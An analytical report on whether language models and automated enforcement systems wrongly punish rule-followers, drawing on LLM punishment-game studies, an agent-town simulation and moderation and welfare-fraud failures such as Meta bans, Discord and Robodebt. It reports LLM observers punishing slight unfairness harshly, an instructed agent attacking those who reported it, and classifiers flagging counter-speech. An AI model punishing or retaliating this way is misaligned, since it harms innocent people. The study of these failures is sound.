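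Other reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, largely avoided the institution with sanctions. OpenAI's o1-mini chose it only 28% of the time, and 69% of its agents' contributions were five tokens or fewer. Teo cites a 2025 paper by Li and Shirado as further evidence that reasoning models free ride more in public goods games. In people, unwillingness to contribute often goes together with hostility to those who do, but the two are distinct.

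The ratio also doesn't distinguish between punishing a free rider and punishing a generous agent. A preference for rewards may not carry over to enforcement, because a moderation system can remove a post but usually can't pay its author.

### How often models punish a fair decision

Other researchers have tested language models in third-party punishment games, which more closely resemble an enforcement system. One person divides 30 points with another, and an observer who has 10 points can spend points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. An equal split follows the fairness norm, so punishing it is the closest equivalent to antisocial punishment.

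*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four models in this role: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The experiments used 4,068 model agents and 1,159 adults in total. In the main experiment, each observer made 60 decisions, covering six divisions from 15:15 to 20:10 and ten costs from 0 to 9 points. Each of the 1,017 human participants had a counterpart in every model, which was given that person's age, sex, location and personality scores and told to forget that it was an AI.

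The table gives the share of dividers that each group punished, averaged over the ten costs and calculated from Liu and colleagues' regression estimates.

| Observer | Equal split, 15:15 | Slightly unequal, 16:14 | Most unequal, 20:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 15% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 83% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 65% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 90% | 95% |

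None of the models punished equal splits more than unequal ones, so none had the slope that Teo found in the smaller Qwen models. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini did better than people, because they almost never punished an equal split. DeepSeek-R1 punished equal splits about as often as people did.

People punished 20% of equal splits when punishing was free and 7% when it cost 9 of their 10 points. An observer with 10 points has fewer than a divider with 15, so rivalry may explain some of the punishment. That would fit the effect of price that Sylwester and colleagues described.

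GPT-3.5 punished more than half of the people who had divided the points equally. It did so 42% of the time when punishment was free and 83% of the time when it cost 4 points. A higher cost would normally discourage punishment, so the model probably misunderstood the game. GPT-3.5 is the oldest of the four models, and its replacements don't have this fault. But an operator who saw only that it punished 99% of the most selfish dividers might have concluded that it enforced fairness very well.

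### One point too many

The newer models have a different problem, in that their punishment is miscalibrated. A divider who keeps 16 points has taken one more than an equal share, and punishment takes away all 16. People punished 15% of these dividers, and DeepSeek-V3 punished 92%. Even when the observer had to give up 9 of its 10 points to punish, V3 punished 92% of these dividers, compared with 9% for people and 35% for o3-mini.

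The game exaggerates this severity because it offers only one penalty. An observer who thinks a 16:14 split deserves a small fine can express that only by punishing it less often, as people did. A model that could choose between a warning and a suspension might be more moderate, but this experiment can't show that.

Such a sharp threshold gives dividers a strong reason to split the points equally, as long as the observer sees the division correctly. If the record wrongly shows an equal split as 16:14, the chance of punishment rises from 10% to 15% with human observers and from zero to 92% with V3. A strict model could therefore make no mistakes on accurate data and still punish nearly every compliant person whose data contained a small error. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because they gave every observer accurate information.

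Prompts could also make the models harsher. In the main experiment, observers rated how good or bad they felt before they decided whether to punish. When Liu and colleagues removed these ratings in a second experiment, both people and models punished less. The ratings increased punishment more in GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people. They also made the models more likely to punish slight unfairness and less sensitive to the cost of punishing.

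Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models use something like emotion to decide. A plainer explanation is that a model that has just written a very negative number tends to choose an action consistent with that number. Under either explanation, a question that seems unrelated to the rule can change how many people receive a penalty.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests that earlier cases can have a similar effect. After R1 punished one divider, it used more negative language in its reasoning about the next, and this language was associated with more punishment. People showed no such escalation. Every round involved new dividers, so R1 seems to have treated some of them more harshly because of what a different divider had done.

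The 4,068 agents are less varied than one would expect of a sample that large. The standard deviation in how often people punished was 21 percentage points, compared with 3 points among the 1,017 versions of V3, despite their different personalities. The study therefore provides good evidence about four models under one set of instructions, but the large number of agents adds little to that evidence.

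### Are more capable models more lenient?

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a similar game, FairMindSim, in *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?*, whose 2026 version covers ten models. They conclude that models of middling ability punish rigidly, while the most capable ones show restraint closer to that of people. Several of the researchers also worked on *Outraged AI*, and the human comparison group matches that study's in size and average age, so the two studies are not independent.

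The paper's main evidence is a correlation of −0.56 between how often a model punished and its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge. With only ten models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. The four models that punished most came from two developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so their higher rates of punishment could reflect how those companies train their models.

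Comparing models from the same developer better supports the conclusion. The table shows how often each model punished over the 60 rounds, with the lower-scoring model of each pair first. People punished 35% of the time.

| Developer | Lower-scoring model | Punished | Higher-scoring model | Punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 44% | GPT-5 | 33% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | Gemini 3 Pro | 13% |
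| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 79% | V3.2 | 71% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Instruct | 83% | Qwen3 Thinking | 58% |

The higher-scoring model punished less in all five pairs, which would happen only one time in 32 if ability made no difference. But the gap varied greatly between pairs, and DeepSeek's stronger model still punished twice as often as people did.

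A lower punishment rate isn't necessarily better, because these rates combine equal and unequal splits and so don't show whom a model spared. Gemini 3 Pro punished about eight times in 60 rounds. If FairMindSim used the same six divisions as Liu and colleagues' game, ten of those rounds were equal splits, and some or even all of the eight punishments could have been for equal splits. That is unlikely, but ruling it out would require separate rates for equal and unequal splits.

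The restraint may also have been a way to save points. Observers usually had to give up points to punish, and a formula based only on the observer's own earnings correctly predicted 88% of Gemini 3 Pro's choices. A formula that included a dislike of inequality predicted 92%, so fairness seems to have played some part. A model that held back to save points would not have that reason for restraint when suspending accounts.

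The newest models that Lei and colleagues tested date from 2025 and already have successors. The Qwen models that Teo tested are older, and they are the only ones in these experiments with a published targeting slope. None of these experiments measures how a current model treats people who keep the rules, which is the measurement that matters most for enforcement.

### Attacks on those who report

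Short games with fixed moves leave little room for a grudge to develop. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for two or three days of game time. All ten ran on the same version of Grok, xAI's language model. They could talk, work, vote and make proposals, but also punch, intimidate and rob one another or set fire to buildings.

Two of the three researchers designed CoordX, the system for keeping shared records that they were testing, and all three designed the rules for those records. They therefore had an interest in the result. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published their code and data, which limits the room for selective reporting but doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

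In some versions of the town, an agent could report a crime, and the town penalised the offender if the report was proven. Offenders then committed further crimes against the agents that had reported them. When reports had to be made at the police station, there were 28 such crimes in the version that relied on witnesses and 33 in the version with a signed record of every action. When agents could report from anywhere, there were 15 and 17 respectively.

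Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe crimes against agents that had made reports as retribution, but their data don't establish that motive. These crimes make up between 10% and 14% of all crimes in each version. An offender that chose at random among the nine other agents would direct about 11% of its crimes at each of them, so a single reporter could expect nearly that share without any revenge. A proper test would compare how often offenders attacked the same agents before and after those agents made a report, or compare reporters with agents that had reported nothing, but the study gives neither comparison. Also, 25 of the 33 crimes against reporters in one version came from a single run.

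One agent, Anchor, was also responsible for most of the violence. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentioned physical confrontations. It committed 90% of the crimes when reports required a visit to the police station and 86% when they didn't. In its written reasoning, it treated a report as further conflict. The experiment shows that a language model with such instructions will attack agents that have reported it, but it isn't much evidence that an ordinary model would do so unprompted.

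Penalties did not stop Anchor either. When agents could report from anywhere, an offender typically committed another crime within one game hour of a penalty. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that punishment may not deter an agent whose instructions favour conflict. But by their own rough calculation, crime still gained an agent more influence than it lost on average, so an agent that sought only influence would also have kept offending. An act of intimidation gained 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points with certain proof and 34 with witnesses.

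Other experiments have had mixed results on whether penalties work on language models. In one, models committed fewer simulated crimes when they expected harsher punishment. But in a simulated market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court.

### A judge that cheats

Hyland-Wood and colleagues then divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the town. This host blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. When the host was honest, no crimes took place.

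In another version, the researchers programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes and deleted the evidence. Every four game hours, it also had one of its agents accuse a randomly chosen member of another organisation of intimidation. Over five runs, the host upheld all 55 false accusations, and the town penalised an innocent agent each time. Anchor, which belonged to the host's organisation, committed 71 crimes without penalty. Agents filed 42 complaints about real crimes, and the host rejected all of them.

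Under this host, every penalty fell on agents that had committed no crime, and the only offender went free. This is a pure case of antisocial targeting, but no language model chose it, because the researchers wrote the cheating into ordinary code. The 55 convictions therefore show what a dishonest operator can do when it controls both the evidence and the verdict. They don't show how Grok would judge a case.

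When each organisation instead checked the record for itself, none of the same 55 accusations succeeded. This result also followed from the rules, because the cheating organisation had no say in accusations against the others. The agents could not attack the record-keeping system, so the experiment did not test its security. It does show that evidence the host could not alter protected the two honest organisations, although an independent log outside the host's control might have protected them just as well.

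The victims' reaction was not scripted. Agents from the other two organisations kept reporting crimes, filing 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host had not upheld any. The researchers had expected them to stop reporting once their reports went nowhere, or to strike back. They attempted 5 crimes against the host's agents, compared with 6 when the host was honest, and nobody proposed expelling one of the host's agents. People in Nikiforakis's experiments retaliated against their punishers and stopped cooperating, whereas these agents kept appealing to the judge that had wronged them. An operator who watched only for unrest would therefore have had no sign that the system was convicting the innocent.

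## Wrongful removals and account bans in content moderation

Outside such games, social media companies already use software that takes away people's posts, audiences and sometimes livelihoods. Researchers have tested some of the models built for this work, and platforms publish a few figures about their own mistakes.

### From a post to a ban

Moderation usually begins when another user reports a post or a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) scans it. Many classifiers produce a score instead of a yes-or-no decision. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, estimates the probability that a text breaks a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited ShieldGemma and counted any text that scored above 0.5 as a violation. A platform that raises its threshold will wrongly remove fewer posts but miss more violations.

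When Meta removes a post, it may give the account a strike. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes how strikes work in its decision *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The first strike usually brings only a warning. Further strikes bring restrictions, and Meta disables an account that reaches a threshold, with a separate threshold for severe strikes. Strikes expire after a year, and for most violations Meta gives no strike if the post is more than 90 days old.

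Meta can also ban an account for a single violation that is serious enough, such as posting child sexual exploitation material or a credible threat of violence. The Board calls this the "one and done" approach. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on appeals against bans.

Banning an innocent user through strikes takes several mistakes, but one is enough when a single violation can lead to a ban. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at less than one in every 1,000 posts. Mistakes aren't random, so if a classifier regularly misclassifies someone's posts, that person can collect one strike after another. People who quote what they oppose are at particular risk. If mistakes were random and happened at a rate of one in 1,000, someone who posted 500 times in a year would have about a 40% chance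 of wrongly losing at least one post, but only about one chance in 6,000 of losing five or more.

### Condemning hate by repeating it

Counter-speech answers or condemns hateful speech, and it often repeats the words it opposes. A classifier based only on the words will treat the reply like the original. Illingworth's TikTok warning about threatening videos, which was removed, posed a similar problem.

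Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues built *HateCheck* (2021), a set of short test sentences, to expose such weaknesses. Two of its 29 kinds of test cover counter-speech. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists 173 sentences that quote hate to denounce it, such as one saying it is deeply hurtful to state that a group "are scum". Another 141 denounce hate without quoting a whole statement, for example by telling someone to stop calling a group disgusting.

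The table gives the share of these sentences that each classifier correctly treated as harmless.

| Classifier | Quotes the hate | Refers to it directly |
|---|---|---|
| First research model | 26.6% | 29.1% |
| Second research model | 32.9% | 29.8% |
| Perspective (Google) | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| SiftNinja (commercial) | 79.8% | 79.4% |

Perspective, which many platforms used, wrongly flagged more than four in five. SiftNinja did better only because it rated almost everything as harmless, so it missed most of the hate speech.

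*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three small, openly available language models on HateCheck. Counter-speech was again the hardest part, even though language models can take a whole sentence into account. The best of the three, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, misclassified 93.75% of sentences that repeat a hateful statement to condemn it. Most of its mistakes across the whole test were false positives, so it must also have flagged the great majority of the hateful sentences. Its targeting slope for this kind of speech was therefore close to zero, which means that condemning hate gave people almost no protection from being flagged, much as contributing did not protect players in Muscat from punishment.

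Changing the prompt helped in some cases. When Melis and colleagues told another model, Mistral, that attacks on someone's personality or opinions don't count as hate speech, its error rate on misleading but harmless sentences fell from 35% to 23%, but Mistral also missed more hate written in disguised spelling. Longer definitions made Llama 3 worse on the misleading sentences.

### Reclaimed slurs

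Chance and Chang studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves with pride or affection. They audited four general-purpose language models and four built for moderation, using 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. They considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed and the rest derogatory.

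The models' agreement with the judges ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only two of the models beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions. The models were least accurate on the slur reclaimed in Black communities, so an average error rate would understate the risk to Black users.

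The worst result came from WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, which flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its overall accuracy of 37% implies that it also flagged about 90% of the derogatory uses, so it flagged people who used the words harmlessly slightly more often than people who used them as insults. This is technically a positive slope, but WildGuard flagged almost everything, so it hardly singled anyone out, and its designers meant it to screen conversations with chatbots.

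Chance and Chang also added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language was allowed. The model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They interpret this as greater leniency without better judgement. That seems a little harsh, since scores fell by 0.07 more for reclaimed uses, but the change would also let more insults through.

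### Can classifiers learn the difference?

A much simpler kind of program can do well if its developers train it to distinguish using a slur from condemning it. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) reports a test in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, with 72 abusive uses of misogynistic slurs and 72 sentences that condemn the same slurs. The researchers hid the slurs, so a classifier had to rely on the surrounding words, such as the Hindi for "don't say" or "wrong". The best statistical classifier they tested flagged 58 of the 72 abusive uses and none of the condemnations. If condemning a slur counts as one unit better than using it, the slope is −0.81.

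The sentences came from a controlled test set in which a few phrases marked the condemnations, so real arguments would be harder to classify. The researchers also consider the 14 missed insults the more dangerous kind of error. Leniency towards counter-speech can help abusers too. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that they flagged harmless uses of slurs but also passed some hateful comments as counter-speech. If a platform exempted everything that looked like a quotation, abusers would soon use quotation marks to get insults past moderation.

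These results may not apply to the systems large platforms now use, because the language models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier and most are small. Meta says its newer systems understand more context, including the slang of niche subcultures. In one early test, they caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the co-chairs of the Oversight Board wrote that Meta's plan could reduce wrongful removals if it met its goals. Meta's announcement gives results for scams, solicitation and impersonation but not for counter-speech, where an improvement would matter most to people who help uphold the rules.

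### Organised reporting

Mass reporting lets users turn a moderation system against someone they dislike. Suppose a woman exposes a group of scammers, and the group's members retaliate by reporting her account. Their grudge then determines which posts the platform's software examines.

How well mass reporting works depends on what the group reports. Reporting the same post many times should achieve little, unless the platform treats the number of reports as evidence of guilt, because a language model that reads the same post again usually gives the same answer. Chance and Chang queried each model three times, and of the five models that explained their decisions, three gave essentially identical explanations every time. If each report instead led to an independent review with a 2% chance of a mistake, 50 reports of one post would have a 64% chance of producing at least one wrong verdict.

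Reporting many different posts is more dangerous. Suppose the woman has posted 300 times in the past 90 days and the software wrongly removes 2% of the harmless posts it reviews. If users normally report five of her posts, she can expect 0.1 wrongful removals. If the scammers report all 300, she can expect six, even though the software's error rate hasn't changed. The Board found that Meta's public pages are inconsistent about whether a 30-day restriction on creating content follows five strikes or ten, so the woman couldn't tell from them whether six strikes would trigger it. Meta's 90-day limit at least stops attackers from searching through years of old posts for minor violations.

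The danger is greater if she also quotes the scammers' threats in her warnings, because a classifier may then misread far more than 2% of her posts. If users report people who expose wrongdoing more than anyone else, the system could have a positive slope even though its error rate is the same for everyone.

When users report a whole account, Meta looks at its name, profile picture, strike history and a limited number of recent posts. This limits how many posts a reporting campaign can put at risk of being wrongly judged. But the strike history may include mistaken strikes from earlier campaigns, which would make the account look worse.

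False reports used as training data could also do lasting damage by teaching a model to associate the targets' opinions or topics with violations. Meta says that before it uses a new model, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This comparison should catch a model that has learned to flag innocent posts, if it includes enough of the targets' posts.

Mass reporting is a plausible form of retaliation, but very little public data exists on how often it succeeds. One commenter on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) described losing an Instagram account of more than 15 years after copyright complaints. The complaints could have been malicious, mistaken or correct, and one side's description isn't enough to tell which. Meta's global error figures average over all removals, so they don't show whether posts that many people reported together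 are wrongly removed more often.

Reports can also achieve too little, as the Board's own case shows. A man with more than 70,000 Instagram followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the posts only after she complained to employees she knew, and its first review missed the threats. A system that acted on every report would better protect people like her, but it would also give organised attackers more power.

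### What Meta's error figures cover

Meta publishes its enforcement precision, the share of its removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of false positives between those two points.

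These figures are good evidence against antisocial targeting overall. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 posts break the rules and Meta removes 1,000 posts, 90% of them correctly. That removes 45% of the violating posts and only about 0.1% of the others, so a violating post is hundreds of times as likely to be removed as one that follows the rules.

However, Meta decides which removals were correct. If its reviewers mistake counter-speech for hate speech, they will count removing it as correct. Meta has acknowledged that better training changed how reviewers labelled the samples it uses to estimate how common violations are, so its measurements depend on who does the labelling. The average could also hide frequent wrongful removals in a small group, since even a large rise in mistakes there would barely change it.

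Even a low error rate leaves many mistakes on Facebook and Instagram, where users produce hundreds of billions of posts each quarter. An error rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. Meta says its rate is below 0.1%, so the true number would be lower.

Meta also says that its new language models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If both figures are right, the models separate violating posts from harmless ones better than people do. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the figures come from tests Meta has run since March. Both figures are relative, so nobody can calculate how often the models are wrong without knowing the reviewers' error rate. If reviewers made 100 mistakes on a set of posts, the models would make 87, and those mistakes could affect different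 people. Some Meta employees have warned that the company is replacing reviewers too quickly and with too little oversight.

### The disputed Meta bans

Meta gave those percentages in its reply to a July 2026 New York Times investigation, which Constantin summarised. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review.

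Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Meta may have been right that someone was misusing the accounts, but it punished the victim of the hack. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the Times intervened. In another case, Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and then restored it again.

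Meta's spokesman cited the 13% and 10% figures and said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence that the new language models make wrongful bans. But the percentages can't be used to defend the bans either, because they compare the new tools with human reviewers and don't include an error rate for the older tools. Meta's statement covers only those five accounts, not those of the many other users who have complained.

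The evidence in these cases suggests that Meta's sanctions were miscalibrated. A permanent ban is a severe penalty to impose on weak evidence, and the single appeal did not correct the mistakes. The reporting does not suggest that Meta was retaliating against Hanson or Rodney. Showing antisocial targeting would require comparing their treatment with how Meta treated actual fraudsters and people who shared exploitation material.

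Complaints can't provide that comparison because they leave out the correct decisions. Swindlers rarely report that Meta was right to ban them, and users whose accounts it correctly left alone have nothing to report. A thousand justified complaints could come from 10,000 bans, of which 10% were wrong, or from a million bans, of which 0.1% were wrong. Even if a large majority of banned users were innocent, that would not establish a positive slope, as the earlier base-rate example showed.

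More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The signatures show that many people object to Meta's procedure, but they don't show how often Meta bans people wrongly. People can sign without having lost an account, and some wrongly banned users will never have heard of the petition. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), the group behind the petition also offers account-recovery services, so it benefits from public concern about bans.

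### The Oversight Board's findings

The Oversight Board's June decision was its first on a permanent account ban. It upheld the ban on the man who had threatened the journalist, so the case isn't an example of a wrongful sanction. But the Board found serious problems with how Meta bans people.

One problem was the lack of intermediate penalties. Before the ban, Meta had restricted the man's account ten times, seven times for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live. Instagram offers live broadcasting only to users with more than 1,000 followers, and many of them never use it. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for policy violations, so a repeat violator can go from a penalty that barely affects them to losing the account permanently. The Board suggested making accounts read-only for a set period, which would prevent further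 violations without permanently removing the account.

Reviewers also lacked a clear framework for banning accounts over a single violation. Meta told them to consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board thought this guidance was so broad that two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same evidence. It conceded that rules can also be too rigid, and recommended more detailed criteria that still leave room for context.

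Both findings are about poorly calibrated penalties. Meta's were too weak for a persistent offender, and then its only option was a permanent ban. There is no sign in the Board's evidence that people who behaved better were treated worse.

The Board also received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission, mostly from users who did not understand their bans or believed them to be wrong. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. We would expect this if wrongful bans mainly came through the single-violation route, where one mistaken decision is enough for a ban. But innocent people also have more reason to dispute this accusation publicly than any other, and guilty people have a strong reason to deny it. Other users said that strangers had taken over their accounts, as happened to Rodney.

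### Discord's 8,400 bans

Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, is a rarer case of a company that counted its mistakes and explained their cause. Its software compares uploaded images with known harmful material. In a statement that GMX (2026) quoted, Discord said that such matching can produce false positives, so a staff member always reviews a match before the company acts. The software was meant only to pause the user's uploads during the review.

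A bug made it ban the account instead and stopped the ban from ending automatically after staff had cleared the user. Windows Central (2026) also reported that about 8,200 accounts were affected from May until early July, and another 200 over a single weekend. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), the images included spreadsheets, chessboards and pictures from games. Discord said it had restored every affected account.

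The evidence here clearly supports miscalibration. The image matching made mistakes, but Discord had expected those and provided for human review. The larger fault was a software bug that imposed the wrong penalty, a ban, and kept it in place even when reviewers found the user innocent. Human review therefore protects users only if the software acts on the reviewers' decisions.

Posting a chessboard is no better or worse than posting a photograph of a dog, so the bans weren't antisocial targeting, and nothing suggests a motive for retaliation. Even Discord's unusually precise count doesn't give an error rate, because the company's statement doesn't include the number of correct matches in the same period.

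### Campaign accounts in the autumn of 2026

On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Its administrators couldn't get back in for several hours. According to Wallace, Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and its automated protections had wrongly taken the account down.

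Either explanation would make this a false positive in a system that detects abnormal activity. A successful protest produces such activity, so the most effective organisers may be the most likely to be flagged. Whether that is a positive slope depends on how often the same system catches real spammers and hostile bots. The coalition was criticising the American government, not Meta. Meta changed its explanation, which makes the company less reliable as a source but is not evidence of a political motive. An investigator testing for such a motive would need to know what happened to other accounts with equally sudden bursts of activity.

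In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the electoral court on 10 October that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, partly by restricting the sharing of some of Lula's posts. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta employees had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later said it had been treated unfairly too.

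Favouring one candidate would be a serious abuse, but it would not be antisocial targeting unless Lula's campaign had also followed the rules better. The restrictions cited in the original complaint came before it, so they can't have been revenge for it.

Meta's own explanation implies that the failure was miscalibration. Brazil's electoral prosecutors doubted that explanation because the errors differed between the candidates. They told the court that Meta had not fully explained how its AI tool treated content about each of them. A technical fault can affect two accounts differently if they post different things or attract different audiences. Meta's records of what triggered each restriction would be needed to distinguish such a fault from favouritism.

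## Fraud flags and refused entry

Benefit agencies are easier to examine than Meta because auditors, courts and public inquiries can make them explain how they reached a decision. In three of the best-documented failures, the software, or the staff who worked from its output, applied fixed rules that a clerk could have followed with a calculator, and no machine learning was involved.

### Robodebt: honest reports and annual averages

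Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings while claiming benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who couldn't do so received a demand for repayment, often with a 10% fee.

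This works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But a casual worker might earn A$400 a fortnight for half the year and A$1,600 for the other half, and claim benefits only in the first half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight. This example uses a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The table compares a worker who reports the A$400 with one who has the same earnings but reports nothing.

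| | Honest worker | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings reported per fortnight | A$400 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$350 | A$500 |
| Benefit due according to the average | A$50 | A$50 |
| Debt demanded for 13 fortnights | A$3,900 | A$5,850 |
| Debt actually owed | A$0 | A$1,950 |

The cheat faces the larger demand only because the cheat really owes A$1,950. Averaging adds the same false debt of A$3,900 to each demand. After paying, each keeps A$650 in benefits, so the honest worker gains nothing by telling the truth. If repaying a real debt doesn't count as a penalty, the targeting slope is zero, apart from the fee. The honest worker could have avoided the discrepancy only by falsely reporting A$1,000 a fortnight, and would have lost A$3,900 in benefits by doing so.

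Few claimants had the steady income that the rule assumed. Peter Whiteford analysed the department's data for the Royal Commission into the scheme, and Austaxpolicy published a summary. Among people with earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit, and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments.

Cooperating with a Centrelink income review didn't always protect people from a wrong debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) describes a security guard, Mr S, who said he had claimed only when he had no work. The website asked him to confirm his annual income, and he confirmed it because it was correct. The system then averaged that income and calculated a debt of A$3,777.43, which officials reduced to zero after he asked for a reassessment. The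 system would also have averaged his income if he had ignored the letters.

The department did find real overpayments. In three of the five cases the Ombudsman lists, the person still owed something after a correction, although the five debts together fell from A$16,211 to A$1,210. These people had complained, so their cases probably overstate the typical error. Averaging could also work in a claimant's favour. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), about 202,000 of the 648,000 people in a class action had debts that officials calculated from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence.

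### Why the early checks missed it

The department's best defence was that its suspicions were no less accurate after automation. About 20% of the people it contacted owed nothing, much the same as when staff had investigated each case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted this comparison and objected to calling the 20% an error rate, on the grounds that it is reasonable to ask someone to explain a discrepancy.

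But the 20% left out the most serious mistakes, because a person who never saw the letter, or couldn't find payslips from six years earlier, was given a debt and so wasn't counted. The department had not modelled how many debts were too high. It had also stopped using its legal powers to get records from employers, so claimants had to find the evidence themselves.

The unchanged percentage should have aroused suspicion. Staff had previously investigated only about 20,000 of the riskiest discrepancies a year, out of roughly 300,000. The department now planned 783,000 reviews in a year, including many less suspicious cases, so we would expect a larger share of the people reviewed to owe nothing. If the share stayed the same, one possible reason is that more innocent people were failing to prove their innocence. Even at a constant 20%, the number of people wrongly suspected would rise from about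 4,000 a year to 157,000.

The Ombudsman's investigation also relied on what officials disclosed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

Deanna Amato's court case finally forced the government to concede. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) reports that the department sent eight letters to her old address, added a 10% penalty to a debt of A$2,754, and seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt. After she sued, officials asked her former employer and bank for records and found that she had been overpaid A$1.48.

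The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected A$751 million of this and later promised to refund it. It had continued the scheme even though a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt but leave the rule in force for everyone else. A 2021 settlement provided A$112 million, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

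The Royal Commission found in 2023 that a minister had abused his power by using benefit recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme. The minister rejected that finding. If the Commission was right, this was retaliation by a person, and the agency's control of the files made it easier.

### MiDAS: fraud findings without a caseworker

Michigan's unemployment agency automated accusations of fraud in October 2013, two years before Robodebt began, when it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The system used fixed rules to compare claimants' statements with employers' records. According to court records, MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, a method much like Robodebt's. It then sent a questionnaire and could record fraud if no answer arrived within ten days. The agency demanded repayment and added penalties of up to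 four times the disputed amount.

State officials said that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud (Michigan Public, 2015). They had reason to look for savings, since the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the state re-examined some of them and found that 93% were wrong. Government Technology reports that the agency admitted falsely accusing about 20,000 people in cases that no employee had checked. Staff were involved in about 28,000 other findings, which had a lower but still significant error rate.

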